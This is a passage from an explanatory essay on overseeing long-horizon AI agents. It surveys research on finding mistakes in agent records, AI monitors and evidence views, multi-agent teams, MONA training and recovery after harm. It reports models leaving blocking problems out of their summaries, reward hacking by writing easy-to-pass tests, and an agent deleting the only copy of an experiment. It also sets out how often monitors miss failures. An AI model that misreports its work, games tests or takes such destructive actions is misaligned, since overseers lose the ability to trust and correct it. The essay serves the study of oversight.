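Whichever estimate is more accurate, a reviewer who spends an hour on a 27-hour task has about two minutes to check each hour of skilled work. An agent working at the limit of its horizon also fails half the time, so the reviewer can't assume that most of the results are sound.

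### Finding the first mistake in a record

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. They counted a step as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

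After a first mistake, the agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. In software and computer use, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. A reviewer who checks only the end of a record will therefore usually see no sign of failure. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

Rahman and colleagues then turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six AI models to find the first mistakes. They also scored how well the models told failed runs from correct ones, using F1, which combines the share of failed runs that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The last column below gives the F1 score for flagging every run as failed.

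| Type of task | Average steps in the runs studied | Best model: exact step | Best model: within three steps | Best F1 | F1 for flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28 | 27% | 49% | 70% | 68% |
| Computer use | 33 | 32% | 54% | 88% | 86% |
| Science | 10 | 63% | 84% | 80% | 54% |

The F1 scores for software and computer use are barely better than those of a rule that involves no judgment, though they look respectable. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs and 55% of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and 17%. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.8 for GPT-5.5 and 0.5 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 flagged runs on much less evidence than Opus 4.6 did, but neither was good at telling failed runs from correct ones. Stronger models released since then may do better.

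Rahman and colleagues' main comparison includes no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would do better than these models. The annotators can't serve as a human baseline because their labels are the answer key. They agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake (a kappa of 0.73), which suggests that people who read a record carefully can often find it. Their agreement doesn't show how often a reviewer would find the first mistake in a few minutes, or in a record of several hundred steps.

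TRAVERSE also leaves out harms that don't stop the agent from finishing its task. In one run that still counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. A separate safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, about one for every 39 runs, and a simple keyword search missed 77% of them. The count is approximate because AI models made the final decisions in this audit, and they disagreed more about safety than about other questions.

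Rahman and colleagues trained a smaller model, Scout, on the annotated runs, and it located mistakes better than the much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on a computer-use benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This is good evidence that checking steps can make agents more reliable, but Scout learned what counts as a mistake from the annotators. It might therefore not flag the lender's dropped records if the annotators would have accepted them.

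Chen and colleagues warn in their survey of long-horizon agents that if developers train and evaluate agents with step-by-step signals that share the same assumptions about progress, the evaluation can miss whatever the training missed.

### Showing reviewers the evidence

Sun and colleagues tried reorganising the record before anyone judges it. Their program splits the record into pieces, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a command and its result. It groups pieces from the same request, links related requests, and keeps each piece traceable to its source. In the lender's study, a view like this could put the original question about all customers beside the command that dropped 2,000 of them and the reported figure of 1%.

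To test these evidence views, Sun and colleagues took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to one of the agent's decisions. AI models acting as monitors saw the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. The eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions with the original record and in 37–61% with evidence views. For three of the models, the average with the original record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

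The monitors knew that each of these sessions contained a decision worth raising. In another test, three of them had to distinguish 50 such sessions from 50 that needed no alert.

| Model | Original record: alerts when needed / not needed | d′ | Evidence view: alerts when needed / not needed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 0.1 | 94% / 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 0.3 | 58% / 30% | 0.7 |
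| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 0.3 | 54% / 16% | 1.1 |

The views improved sensitivity for all three models, although 50 sessions of each kind give only rough estimates. GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly everything because it raised an alert almost every time, so its alerts would be of little use to a busy reviewer.

The monitors in these comparisons were all AI models, so it is plausible but untested that evidence views would help people find the same decisions. The sessions also favour harms that people can see quickly, because each one entered the benchmark only after a user objected. A decision like the lender's, which nobody would question until months later, couldn't have been included this way.

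Sun and colleagues also built the views into a review process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave it five research tasks, each with a hidden problem. In one, samples derived from the validation data had leaked into the training data, so an apparent improvement wasn't real. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the review process and in none without it. But it attempted each task only once with the process and once without, and every task contained a problem, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms.

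### When the report leaves the problem out

A reviewer who has no time to read the full record will probably read the agent's own summary. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the company's new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The new models also took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks.

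Omissions like these make a summary that mentions no obstacle weaker evidence that the run went smoothly. If an agent meets an obstacle in 10% of its runs and mentions it nine times out of ten, about 1.1% of the summaries that mention no obstacle come from runs that had one. If the agent mentions only six obstacles out of ten, that figure rises to 4.3%. The reviewer would see the proportion of summaries that mention an obstacle fall from 9% to 6%, and might conclude that the agent was meeting fewer obstacles.

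When agents work in teams, the problem may be missing from the full record too, because no agent looked for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent wrote the whole program, and sometimes a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

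Programs written by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for two others, and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

A lower share isn't always an oversight, because Srinivasan and colleagues gave the agents conflicting goals. Catching 95% of the cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the target was $1,000. But teams also tested the finished program less often, so they found harm less often, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Across all five models, these differences accounted for 84% of the average gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that identified the behaviours in each record had access to the run's outcome. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller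 and these behaviours explained them less well.

A reviewer can read eight accurate reports about eight working parts and find no evidence that the combined program misses patients. Asking for a test of the finished program would help, but reading the reports more carefully wouldn't. Srinivasan and colleagues got the best results when the manager wrote a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

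### Rewarding each step by its expected value

Reviewing records doesn't change what the agent learns to do. When developers train an agent on final results, they also reward the steps that led to those results, including steps whose effects no reviewer understands. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed rewarding each step separately instead.

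In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the step at time t that leads to the largest total

r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ again gives later rewards less weight. With MONA, the agent learns to maximise only

r_t + approval_t

where approval_t is an overseer's rating of how valuable the step is likely to be in the long run. The agent is short-sighted, because later rewards don't count towards the current step, and the overseer does the looking ahead.

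Suppose the lender trains its agent by scoring how well each finished analysis predicts late payments among the customers whose records the agent kept. Dropping incomplete records raises the final score by 5 points, because the remaining customers are easier to predict. In ordinary training, the agent learns to drop records because that earns the extra 5 points. With MONA, those points don't count towards the decision to drop records. If the overseer rates keeping the records 1 point higher than dropping them, the agent learns to keep them, even if the overseer doesn't know that dropping them inflates the score.

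MONA protects against strategies that increase reward only through later steps. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. But MONA also prevents an agent from learning a good long-term strategy unless the overseer recognises the value of its early steps.

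MONA fails if the overseer lacks foresight. An overseer who gives an extra point for a tidy dataset will teach the agent to drop the records. Overseers will often face close calls like this, and even experts comparing two policies picked the more effective one only 65% of the time. MONA also can't help when the harm comes from a single step, such as the headphones advice, because raters already judge that step on its own.

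Under MONA, overseers can't make up for poor foresight by waiting to see what happens. If they rated each step after learning the outcome, later results would again reward earlier steps, and the agent could learn strategies that nobody understood. Preventing those strategies therefore means losing the hindsight feedback that corrects what people fail to foresee. Developers have to decide whether they are more worried about such strategies or about unforeseen harms. MONA alone would be a poor choice for small, distant harms that overseers often miss.

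### Comparing the remedies

A lender worried about its agent's studies has several options besides changing how it trains the agent.

| Remedy | What it could do about the dropped records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on each step | Stop the run when the number of customers changes | Each check covers a fault that somebody expected |
| Evidence views | Show the dropped records next to the reported 1% | The reader still has to see why they matter |
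| AI reviewers | Read every step of every run | Many misses, many false alarms or both |
| Reversible actions | Keep the records so that somebody can redo the analysis | The lender can't take back loans it has made |
| Recovery after harm | Correct the report and warn the people who used it | Somebody has to discover the harm first |

Some of the most encouraging evidence is for automatic checks. After a first mistake, the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes, but failing tests and error messages alerted them. The tasks differed in other ways too, and Rahman and colleagues treat the comparison as preliminary. Tests can also miss changes in what a program does. To build another part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues made 500 such changes, and the programs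 still passed all their existing tests.

People can make an agent's actions reversible without foreseeing a particular harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several safeguards of this kind, including permission checks before an agent acts, isolated environments, and ways to roll back its actions. Such safeguards could have prevented some serious losses in Rahman and colleagues' runs, where about three-quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible. None of these actions was necessary for the task, so blocking them would have interfered little with the agents' work.

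Being able to undo an action protects against distant harms only if it can still be undone when somebody notices the problem. A lender that keeps backups for 30 days can restore the dropped records in the first month, but the late payments may not appear until the sixth. Asking a person to approve every irreversible step has a different weakness, because most requests will be harmless and people tend to miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare.

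*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do once it has caused harm. In one of its 50 test scenarios, an agent had posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public channel. It deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the file in the right channel and told the people concerned. Deleting the message doesn't help if somebody has already copied the file, so recovery can limit some harms but not undo them.

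Li and colleagues trained a small model on 1,130 human comparisons of recovery plans and used it to choose among ten plans for each scenario. They estimate that people would prefer the resulting recovery to the unaided agent's recovery 67% of the time. All the scenarios began after the harm had been detected, so the study did not test detection, which is the hardest part when a harm is slight or months away.

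People's preferences may also be a poor guide to recovery. When two raters compared the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15). Raters favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans at the expense of thoroughness or longer-term benefits. An agent trained on such preferences might correct the 1% figure in the lender's report but keep dropping incomplete records in its next study.
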